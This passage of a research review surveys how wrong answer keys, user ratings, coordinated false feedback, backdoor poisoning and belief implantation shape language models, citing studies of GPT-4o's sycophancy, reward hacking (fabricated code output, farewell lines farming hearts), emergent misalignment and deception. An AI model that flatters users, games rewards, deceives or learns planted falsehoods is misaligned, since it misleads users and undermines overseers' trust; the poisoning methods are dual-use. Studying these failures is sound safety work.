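J can be positive across a whole dataset but negative on the questions whose keys are wrong. Suppose 90 percent of the keys are correct, but the key for Australia's capital is Sydney. On that question the checker rejects every correct answer and accepts Sydney, so J is negative. The model can learn to answer Canberra only if what it learns from other questions outweighs the reward for Sydney.

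Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, studied that balance. They derived a critical share of wrong keys:

ρ_c = γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

G_c and G_n are the average strengths of the training signals from correctly and wrongly labelled questions. The factor γ measures how much learning the right answer to one question helps with another. If the two signals are equally strong, the critical share of wrong labels is 50 percent when γ is 1 and 20 percent when γ is 0.25. Below that share, correct answers should become more likely early in training, even on the wrongly labelled questions.

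The result assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong one in the key, so it doesn't cover errors in the key that the model already makes. Developers also can't easily use the formula to set a limit, because γ depends on the model and the questions.

Yang and colleagues also distinguish wrong keys by whether the model ever gives the same wrong answer. If the key for Australia's capital is "purple", the model probably never matches it, so every answer gets zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If the key is "Sydney", the model will sometimes match it, and training reinforces the mistake. They tested both kinds by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800 mathematics problems. The table shows its average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

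| Share of wrong keys | Answers the model would not give | Answers the model does give |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

The starting model scored 24.8 percent. With 90 percent of the answer keys wrong, training still raised its score by more than 11 points if the wrong answers were ones it would not give, but lowered it if they were its own mistakes. At noise rates from 30 to 70 percent, the scores for the two kinds of wrong answers were less than 2 points apart. On tests in other subjects, training on the model's own mistakes was more harmful throughout. At 50 percent noise, for example, it scored 49.1 percent after training on its own mistakes and 57.2 percent after training on answers it would not give.

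### Why random noise may understate the harm of human error

Randomly flipped labels don't teach a model any consistent error. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested errors that follow a pattern. They trained models on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and introduced different kinds of errors into a perfect checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning but barely changed the final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers written in a particular format had the same effect, because the model learned to avoid that format.

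Consistently accepting certain kinds of wrong answers did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers that were close to the true one, the model soon earned a reward almost every time and stopped improving. When it accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent, compared with 85.6 percent for clean training. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, because the model learned to write code and then make up the code's output. Shao and colleagues had also rewarded answers for containing "python", but this improved Qwen2.5-Math, which was already good at reasoning in code, so the same faulty reward can have opposite effects on different models.

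The initial error rate did not predict the damage. In one comparison, a checker that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the true value caused a collapse. A checker that accepted wrong answers on both sides made more errors, but it only stopped the model from improving.

Human errors often resemble these patterned errors more than random label flips, because annotators share misconceptions and tend to prefer confident writing. People's wrong answers also tend to be plausible, so a model is likely to produce them and be rewarded. Where errors are concentrated in a few difficult subjects, a test that averages over many subjects would show little of the damage.

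Some human errors may be less harmful than random ones. Annotators are more likely to make mistakes when two answers are almost equally good, and choosing the slightly worse one then does little harm. Patterned errors can also be harmless if the model doesn't learn to exploit them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of programming problems in which incomplete tests accepted some incorrect code. Accepting this code raised the reward during training by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems.

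The BIRD experiment shows that real mistakes can be harmful, but not that they are more harmful than random ones, because Zhu and Kang compared the original items only with corrected ones. A direct test would add random errors to 62 percent of the corrected items and compare training on that set with training on the originals.

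## Feedback from the public: honest ratings and deliberate false teaching

A company that trains a model on its users' ratings doesn't know how many are wrong or in which direction, unlike researchers who corrupt labels themselves in an experiment. Users choose whether to rate an answer, and nobody trains them or checks their ratings. Most users probably rate honestly, but honest ratings can still mislead a model, as OpenAI discovered in April 2025.

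### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days later, described the new version's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

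OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

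A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose training combines two rewards:

r = (1 − w) · r_main + w · r_user

Here r_main is the main reward, r_user is a reward fitted to users' ratings, and w is the share of the weight given to r_user. Suppose r_main is 0.2 lower for answers that agree with a mistaken user than for answers that correct the user, while r_user is 0.4 higher. The table shows the effect at β = 10 on a model that agrees with mistaken users 20 percent of the time before this training.

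| Weight on users' ratings (w) | Lead of agreeing answers in the combined reward | Rate of agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 3% |
| 0.2 | −0.08 | 10% |
| 0.33 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | +0.10 | 40% |

At w = 0.2 the combined reward is still higher for corrections, but the model agrees three times as often as it would under the main reward alone. User ratings can therefore make a model more sycophantic without outweighing the main reward. These figures are invented, since OpenAI has not published its reward weights.

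OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It described no experiment that removed the user ratings and kept the other changes, so how much the ratings contributed to the problem is unknown. The update may also have strengthened a tendency that the model already had. Before the update, OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that in March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT.

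### Why testing did not stop the release

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated evaluations and safety checks and has experts try the model. It also runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none that informed the release specifically measured sycophancy. The safety checks that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users.

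Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good evaluation scores and an A/B test in which users seemed to like the new model. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check for this fault. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to please people in the moment would do well on the test even if its answers had not improved.

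By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

It also said it would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when it collects and uses feedback. That could help with flattery that people tire of or advice that turns out badly, but it would do less about factual errors, because a user who never learns that Australia's capital is Canberra can remain satisfied with "Sydney".

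### Training on hearts

OpenAI published no measurements of how user ratings changed its model, but *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports some for a similar method at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a reply. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would receive a heart, then combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, which relied on paid annotators. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, giving hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and kept the other two weights at 0.7 and 0.3.

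In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the model with the middle weight on hearts received 9.7 percent more hearts than the one with no weight on them, and the model with the highest weight received 28 percent more. Users leave a heart on only about 0.1 percent of replies, so feedback on a small share of replies can change the model that everyone uses. The larger increase is roughly three extra hearts per 10,000 replies.

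The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Strong optimisation also produced reward hacking, in which the model ended its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often left hearts when they ended a conversation, so the model could get a higher reward with a warm farewell.

Han and colleagues state in their introduction that the model maintained helpfulness and safety, but its scores for both fell. The helpfulness score fell further as the weight on hearts rose, while the safety score fell by a similar amount in both versions trained on hearts. The reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals, because people seldom react warmly when a chatbot declines a request.

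The researchers chose hearts partly because hearts predicted whether people would keep using the chatbot. When the share of replies that a new user hearted was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of that user being active in the second week were 8 percent higher. Hearts are a reasonable measure of whether people enjoy a product, but they don't measure whether the answers are true.

### How users' ratings compare with other people's judgments

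Meta had earlier measured the quality of public ratings directly. In August 2022 it opened BlenderBot 3, an experimental chatbot, to adults in the United States, who could rate each message and give a reason for disliking it. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) then had three paid crowdworkers judge each sampled message from the chatbot and took the majority's verdict.

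| User's reaction to the message | Share that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 89.7% |
| No reaction | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-down, other reason | 70.5% |
| Thumbs-down, nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down, inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Thumbs-down, off topic | 38.4% |

A thumbs-up was weak evidence of quality, since messages with one were only 7 points more likely to pass than messages with no reaction. A thumbs-down was more informative, but crowdworkers still approved of 38 to 53 percent of the messages that users disliked for the three main reasons. The users were not necessarily wrong, because someone who marks a reply as off topic knows what they were trying to ask, while a crowdworker has to guess.

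Xu and colleagues also trained one reward model on users' ratings and another on crowdworkers' ratings. The first agreed with crowdworkers' unanimous verdicts 80.7 percent of the time and the second 88.8 percent, although the researchers had about four times as many ratings from users. The test favours the second model because fellow crowdworkers supplied the answers. Adding filtered user ratings to the crowdworkers' ratings raised agreement only to 89.2 percent.

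Many users express approval or annoyance in their next message without pressing a button. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such feedback in two collections of real conversations. WildChat records everyday use of a free chatbot, while LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models. The researchers labelled every user message in 109 conversations, and feedback made up more than half of the later messages. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare.

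Praise also meant different things on the two sites. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were the best written, which suggests that people were thanking the model for handling a demanding task. In LMSYS, they were the worst written, and many came from people who were trying to make the model break its safety rules and praised it when it complied. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would also reward some that broke those rules.

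Liu and colleagues then tested the feedback by using it to train two older models, Mistral and Vicuna, each with 7 billion parameters. They first used KTO, which trains on answers rated individually as good or bad instead of on pairs of answers. This improved Mistral's scores, in one case by a large margin. Vicuna's score barely changed on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and fell from 26.0 to between 21.3 and 24.3 on WildBench, a harder test built from real requests.

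The researchers also tried using the content of complaints. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrote the answers that users had disliked, either with the complaint in view or from the original request alone. Training on the rewrites that used the complaint gave better MT-Bench scores in three of four comparisons but worse WildBench scores in all four. One possible reason is that users' complaints often include wishes they left out of the original request. A model trained on such answers may learn to guess at unstated wishes, which is unhelpful when the instructions are already clear.

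Some of the noise mentioned in the study's title came from GPT-4o-mini, the model used to identify user feedback. In the fully labelled conversations, only 61 percent of the messages it marked as feedback were feedback, and it found only 36 percent of all feedback messages. The training results therefore don't show how well a model would learn from correctly identified feedback messages or from thumbs ratings.

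### Tay and BlenderBot 3

Some users set out to make a chatbot misbehave. In March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a social media chatbot for 18- to 24-year-olds, and took it offline within 24 hours, after it posted racist messages and denied the Holocaust. According to the BBC's *Tay*, Microsoft apologised and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". The company did not explain how the attack worked, and a chatbot can repeat what people write to it without any lasting change to its parameters, so Tay is weak evidence that users can teach a model falsehoods.

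BlenderBot 3, which Meta had advertised as a chatbot that would learn from the public, also produced offensive messages soon after its launch. The project's technical paper, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), explains that training takes place in large batches and that "the model is not updated online". The early replies therefore came from the model as Meta released it and whatever users wrote in the conversation, not from training on public feedback.

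Meta AI reported in its launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), that participants had flagged 0.11 percent of the chatbot's responses as inappropriate. Xu and colleagues later classed about 30 percent of participants as adversarial. They counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5 percent of its messages, a cut-off they call relatively arbitrary. People who sent toxic messages did not necessarily give false ratings. Even in adversarial conversations, crowdworkers approved of 81 percent of the messages that users had liked, compared with about 50 percent of those that users had marked as inappropriate.

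### The request for "divisive facts"

In June 2025 Elon Musk, who owns the social network X and the AI company xAI, asked X users for "divisive facts" to train xAI's chatbot, Grok. The replies were supposed to be politically incorrect but true. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Czopek (2025) found many false statements among the replies. People wrote that exposure to second-hand smoke isn't real, that Michelle Obama is a man, and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

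A request like this, for claims that the sender believes and many others reject, tends to attract shared errors, because conspiracy theories fit that description as well as unpopular truths do. The people who replied may have been sincere, so the false statements are not necessarily deliberate. Either way, a developer would have to check each statement, because judging statements by how many people sent them would favor the most popular myths.

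Czopek's reporting doesn't show that xAI trained Grok on the replies. Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler in July, but xAI had just changed Grok's instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". New instructions take effect without training, so they explain the timing better than the June replies do. An expert whom Czopek interviewed said that Grok learned partly from X posts, so the replies could have entered its training data as ordinary posts, even if xAI never collected them separately.

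### False ratings in a controlled experiment

In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025, revised 2026), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues tested whether people with no special access could teach a model falsehoods by rating its replies. Their simulated attacker could send messages and rate the replies, but could not write the replies or edit the training data. The researchers mixed the false ratings with ordinary preference data and trained open models with 7 billion parameters, mainly using KTO.

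When 200 of 2,000 examples had false ratings, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal over a true one 51 or 65 percent of the time, depending on the version of the attack, up from 5 percent. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34 to 80.7 percent. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only general ability would not have noticed the attack.

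A model that guesses between two options picks the false one half the time, so the 51 percent result could mean that training had removed the model's preference for the truth without teaching it to prefer the falsehood. The results of 65 and 80.7 percent are better evidence that the model had learned the false answer.

The effect on facts almost disappeared when the researchers asked open questions. The model went back to its original answers even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were false. In a preliminary test with 5,000 false ratings among 10,000 examples, it gave the false answer only 16 percent of the time. An attacker is unlikely to supply half of the feedback for a popular chatbot.

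False ratings changed the model's habits more easily than its factual knowledge. With only 200 of them, the model wrote code with a particular security weakness in 60 percent of its open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it replace existing knowledge with a new concept.

The training method mattered too. The researchers report that training on the same data with DPO instead of KTO produced false answers in 11 percent of forced choices and 5 percent of open answers. They call these effects comparable to KTO's, but 11 percent is far below the 51 to 65 percent under KTO. The paper's abstract also describes a single user causing system-wide changes, which is possible only if the developer accepts hundreds of ratings from one person on one subject.

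When the researchers instead gave the attacker direct access to the training data, the same number of false examples led the model to give the false answer in 97 percent of forced choices and 93 percent of open answers. Preference training can therefore teach a false fact thoroughly, but ordinary users have limited control over the data, which makes this much harder for them.

### Why the number of false examples can matter more than their share

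Hillel and colleagues found that the success of deliberate false teaching depended mainly on the number of false ratings, not their share of the data. With 100 false ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that the false ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ratings on other subjects push it in unrelated directions and so don't cancel the effect.

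Suppose 200 people agree to favour Sydney over Canberra as the capital of Australia, and 1,800 honest users favour Canberra. The share p for that question is 0.1, and training makes Sydney less likely. If the group instead gives false ratings about a village that nobody else asks about, p is close to 1. A million ratings on other subjects would not change either figure. The ordinary data in the experiment came from a general-purpose dataset, so the invented animal, like the village, had few or no honest ratings to offset the false ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many false ratings would outweigh honest ratings of the same claim.

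Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found a similar pattern in pretraining. They planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. In the main experiment, the hidden behaviour was producing gibberish. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 false documents into each model's training text.

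The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents were only 0.00016 percent of the training text. The number of false examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers further trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

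The two studies probably agree because adding clean data doesn't contradict the false lesson in either one. Clean text is very unlikely to contain the trigger phrase, and ordinary ratings don't mention the invented animal. Clean data does contradict false claims about common facts. If 250 web pages named Sydney as the capital of Australia, they would have to compete with countless pages naming Canberra. In Krestnikov's experiments, where true and false solutions to the same problems competed directly, the proportion of false text mattered a great deal.

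Attackers who publish web pages also have more control than those who rate answers, because they choose every word, while raters can only reward what the model already produces. That may be why 250 documents were enough to change what the models wrote freely, while thousands of false ratings barely changed open-ended answers about facts. But the experiments differed in their goals, models and stages of training, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

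Further training can undo some of the damage. Souly and colleagues gave another model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor gradually weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had introduced it. Anthropic, which collaborated on the study, notes that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. It adds that attackers must get their text into the training data and that the backdoor must then survive post-training.

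### What companies do about false feedback

There appears to be no publicly documented case of users teaching a commercial model a false fact through coordinated ratings. That is only mildly reassuring, because companies seldom publish their feedback data and an attack on an obscure subject could go unnoticed. Hillel and colleagues say they contacted major providers, but they could not evaluate any safeguards in commercial systems.

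A developer that trains in batches has time to examine feedback before a model learns from it. Meta AI said in 2022 that it had developed methods to remove suspicious feedback or give it less weight, partly by looking at how each user behaved across many conversations. When Xu and colleagues removed users whose ratings often disagreed with a model's predictions, the reward model's accuracy rose only slightly, from 80.7 to 82.0 percent.

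Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested Meta's filters against simulated trolls who gave false labels to a program that learns to recognise unsafe messages. When trolls who mislabelled most of their examples made up half the users, the program's error rate rose from 4 to 31 percent. Filtering both suspicious users and suspicious examples reduced it to 12 percent. The same filter raised the error rate from 21 to 28 percent when the trolls submitted only unsafe messages and marked them all as safe. Coordinated false teaching could look like this second case, since a group with a single aim would repeat the same kind of lie.

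Meta's later work with hearts relied less on filtering. Han and colleagues tried removing ratings that rewarded unsafe answers, but this helped only slightly. They kept adversarial examples in the training data and used the separate safety reward to counteract them. OpenAI's two accounts of the GPT-4o update describe better testing and different weights for feedback, but neither mentions a filter for deliberately false ratings. Better testing could catch a broad change such as flattery, but testers would find a single false fact about a village only if they asked about that village.

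Low participation makes ratings easier to manipulate, even on a question that many people ask. Suppose 10,000 ordinary users receive the same false answer and, at Meta's usual rate, leave 10 hearts. If 100 coordinated users each get that answer and leave a heart, the rate rises from 0.1 percent to about 1.1 percent. The users who left no heart may have known that the answer was false, but Meta's reward model treats a missing heart the same way whether the answer was true or false. The other rewards would then have to penalize the false answer, which they can do only if the annotators behind them knew the truth.

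## Whether a false lesson changes what the model believes

In Hillel and colleagues' experiment with false ratings, models chose a false fact when given two options but mostly gave their original answer to open questions. A false answer may therefore be only a habit tied to one kind of question. Separate tests are needed to distinguish such a habit from a deeper effect, where the model also uses the falsehood in related reasoning, and from a broader one, where its behavior changes on subjects the lesson never mentioned.

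| What changes | How to test for it | Example, after training on "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| The answer to the trained question | Ask the question in the form used in training | The model names Sydney as Australia's capital |
| Related reasoning | Set a task that depends on the fact without mentioning it | The model plans a visit to Australia's parliament and books a flight to Sydney |
| Conduct on other subjects | Ask about something unrelated | The model suggests fraud to a user who needs money |

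These outcomes can occur separately. A model might answer "Sydney" in a quiz and still book the flight to Canberra.

### What researchers mean by belief

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) say that a model believes a fact if it behaves as if it does. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measure "belief depth". They consider a false fact deeply implanted if the model uses it in related tasks, sticks to it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements. To check the model's internal representation, they train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to separate true statements from false ones using only the numbers the model computes while processing them.

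Tests of belief need to challenge the model, because a model that is only pretending can pass easier tests. When Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that a false fact was true, it did well on ordinary questions about the fact but poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning.

### How deeply a false fact can take hold

Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting 24 false facts, mainly in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The first was a prompt written to be as convincing as possible. The second, mechanistic editing, directly changed the parameters that link a subject to a fact. The third was fine-tuning, or further training, on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the falsehood as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents.

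One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether a model used this, the researchers asked for smart-oven code, safety advice for commercial bakeries, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Prompted models and models trained on the documents generally used the false facts in these tasks, but mechanistic editing mostly failed.

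Document-trained models were the only ones that usually stood by a false claim when challenged. The researchers told models that their training had included something false, asked them to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Document-trained models defended it by citing details from the invented documents, while prompted models often abandoned it. Longer reasoning made little difference. One Qwen model's output mentioned that 350°F was the common advice but still gave the false figure of 450°F as its answer.

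Falsehoods that contradicted basic knowledge were harder to instil than plausible claims about recent events. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. On most measures, the probability a model gave to the false answer before training explained about 60 percent of the variation between facts in how well the falsehood took hold. That probability can differ from how tempting the mistake is to people. Many people would guess that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but it may be hard to train a model to say so if it has read "Canberra" thousands of times.

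The probes gave mixed results. A probe trained on ordinary statements classified most implanted falsehoods as true, and the facts they replaced as false. But it did the same for prompted models, which gave up the claims under pressure, so this result alone is weak evidence of belief. A stricter probe, trained to pick out implanted falsehoods in a smaller model, found most of them but missed the most plausible ones. Detecting a falsehood doesn't prove that the model rejects it, because the probe may have responded to the wording of the invented documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

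*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that researchers can't assume they have succeeded in implanting a belief, because the model may be playing a role or may accept the claim only in some contexts. The model that used the false law of gravity and then criticised it fits the second description.

Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model to accept any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on documents about false facts, each preceded by a statement of the fact. They asked simple questions about new false facts and counted the answers that relied on the fact without citing the prompt. Such answers made up 9 percent of the total before training, 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000. But when challenged repeatedly, this model gave up false claims more often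 than models trained on documents about a single fact. Reinforcement learning that penalised any mention of the prompt raised the scores further, but the researchers caution that training against their own measure makes the measure harder to trust.

### Repetition and variety

Models usually adopted a false fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents about it. Slocum and colleagues also kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. More variety barely affected answers to direct questions, but it greatly increased the use of the falsehood in related reasoning. A myth that people repeat in news stories, forum posts and textbooks could therefore affect a model's reasoning more than annotators' mistakes that reach it in one narrow form, such as short answers to quiz questions.

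The researchers also tried invented conversations, which worked as well as documents when the model learned to predict both the user's words and the reply. Training on the reply alone, as developers normally do with demonstrations, had a weaker effect.

The documents' apparent authority hardly mattered, since replacing their invented people and institutions with respected ones, or removing them altogether, made no difference. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model did learn to favour a reliable source, but its training data had shown which source was usually right.

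### True demonstrations that lead to invented answers

Sutradhar and Roger found that fine-tuning models on documents about a single false fact also made them worse at telling real things from fictional ones, although their scores on three tests of general ability hardly changed. They asked the models whether 24 real and 24 fictional things were real, and compared the average probability of "real" for the two groups.

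Even true lessons can have side effects. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on correct answers to factual questions. Before training, they asked the model each question many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

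The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it did learn them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, which the researchers used as a measure of invention. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

Accuracy is the percentage of new questions the model answers correctly. K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the examples are known and half unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6 percent when the model has learned all the known examples and no unknown ones, and 36.4 percent when it has learned all of both.

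The damage was much greater when every example was unknown. After 50 passes through such a set, the model correctly answered only 55.8 percent of questions on facts it had reliably known before. A model trained for just as long on well-known facts scored 98.4 percent. Stopping training when performance on separate test questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes, avoided most of the loss. Removing the unknown examples did too. A common conjecture is that training a model to give answers it has no basis for teaches it to do so in general.

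*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two later findings that help explain the effect. A fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers that accompanied unfamiliar questions in training. The words of newly learned answers also become more probable in unrelated contexts, so a geographer's accurate demonstration about an obscure village could make the model more likely to name that village in reply to other questions. Checking demonstrations for errors would not prevent this, because the geographer's demonstration is accurate.

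### How bad advice in one field can change conduct in others

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on 6,000 coding answers with security flaws, also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the finding. They had GPT-4o write wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned the same model on each set. They then asked 44 questions that might draw out harmful answers. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Wrong advice in every field had this kind of effect, unlike correct advice. Subtle errors caused slightly more harm than absurd ones.

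Reinforcement learning that rewarded inaccurate answers also made OpenAI's o3-mini give harmful answers elsewhere. A judge who consistently approves bad advice could therefore cause the same effect without writing any bad advice. When a weak grader let a model cheat on programming tasks, the model gave no harmful answers on the main test but became more deceptive in other situations.

To look for a cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and suppressing it reduced such answers in the fine-tuned models. The researchers suggest that models learn to imitate many kinds of speaker during pretraining. Bad advice is more likely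 to come from a malicious or sarcastic speaker, so training on it would make the model imitate that speaker on other subjects too.

### How much bad data it takes, and whether good data reverses it

Wang and colleagues mixed right and wrong answers in sets of 6,000. Harmful behavior appeared when 25 percent of the health advice was wrong, but for code the share had to reach 75 percent. The toxic-persona feature was already more active at 5 percent, when the model still gave no harmful answers on the test.

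Training on correct data quickly reversed most of the effect. For a model trained on insecure code, about 120 examples of secure code reduced the rate of harmful answers to 0.1 percent, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 percent. On a broader set of tests, some harmful behaviours did not fully return to their original levels.

Standard tests can miss harmful behavior that remains in a model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the mixture, the model gave harmful answers to standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. But when the prompt asked for the answer in a format resembling code, a model trained on a mixture with only 20 percent insecure code gave harmful answers 22.3 percent of the time.

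Another of their experiments is closer to having a group of teachers who are wrong about one subject. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to general questions, but 8.7 percent of its answers were harmful when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

Dubiński and colleagues also trained models that had already learned from insecure code on 10,000 good conversations. Afterwards, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to code-like prompts 0.41 percent of the time, about ten times its rate on standard questions. The good data removed nearly all the problem, but a developer who tested the model only on the standard questions would probably have missed what remained.

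The spread varies between models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. The models then gave harmful answers 17 to 35 percent of the time, compared with at most 0.4 percent after training on good advice. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared training on secure and insecure code and detected the effect in only 6 of 23 tests after correcting for multiple comparisons. The effect was more severe in larger models.

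### Do ordinary human mistakes have the same effect?

In most of these experiments, every answer in the bad training set was wrong and came from a language model instructed to write it. The errors were therefore similar to one another, closer to the consistent false rule in Krestnikov's experiments than to random mistakes. Annotators who make scattered mistakes also write many correct answers, so training on their work is less likely to make the model favour a malicious speaker.

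Wang and colleagues trained models on mistakes that people had made naturally, including 5,039 poor answers to mathematics questions and 6,000 insecure functions from public software. After they excluded models that had become incoherent, less than 1 percent of answers were harmful. The toxic-persona feature was barely active, and flawed data did little more harm than sound data from the same kind of source. However, models could become incoherent after only 5 to 10 training steps, so some may have had too little training to show a real effect, and the researchers don't rule out that human data could cause one.

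Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many about villains and domination. When they turned these pages into answers but kept the human wording, models trained on them gave harmful answers at most 4.6 percent of the time, and the model with that rate was incoherent in 32 percent of its answers. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages, the rate reached 10.4 percent with little incoherence. The higher rate could come from the question-and-answer structure or from something in machine-written text. Vetter and colleagues know of no case in which fine-tuning on human-written data produced the spread.

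That is less reassuring than it sounds, because many demonstrations now come from other models and some annotators submit machine-written work. But those models are usually meant to answer correctly, unlike the ones that wrote the bad advice in these experiments.

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closer to the case of many teachers. They first added bad medical advice to ordinary training data and tested whether models under pressure contradicted the answers they gave when asked neutrally. With 1 percent bad advice, the honesty score of a Qwen model fell by 25 percent from its original level and that of a Llama model by 8 percent. The results of a second test, of deception, were less clear. The Llama model's deception rate was 25.7 percent with no bad advice, 21.1 percent with 5 percent bad advice and 30.6 percent with 30 percent bad advice.

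The researchers then simulated users talking to an AI therapist. One user was an office worker with a history of alcoholism who wanted to start drinking again. The users, some benign and others biased, rated their conversations, and the Llama model learned from the 10,000 that scored highest.

| Share of biased users | Deception rate after training |
|---|---|
| 0% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% |
| 20% | 28.8% |
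| 50% | 33.5% |
| 100% | 36.5% |

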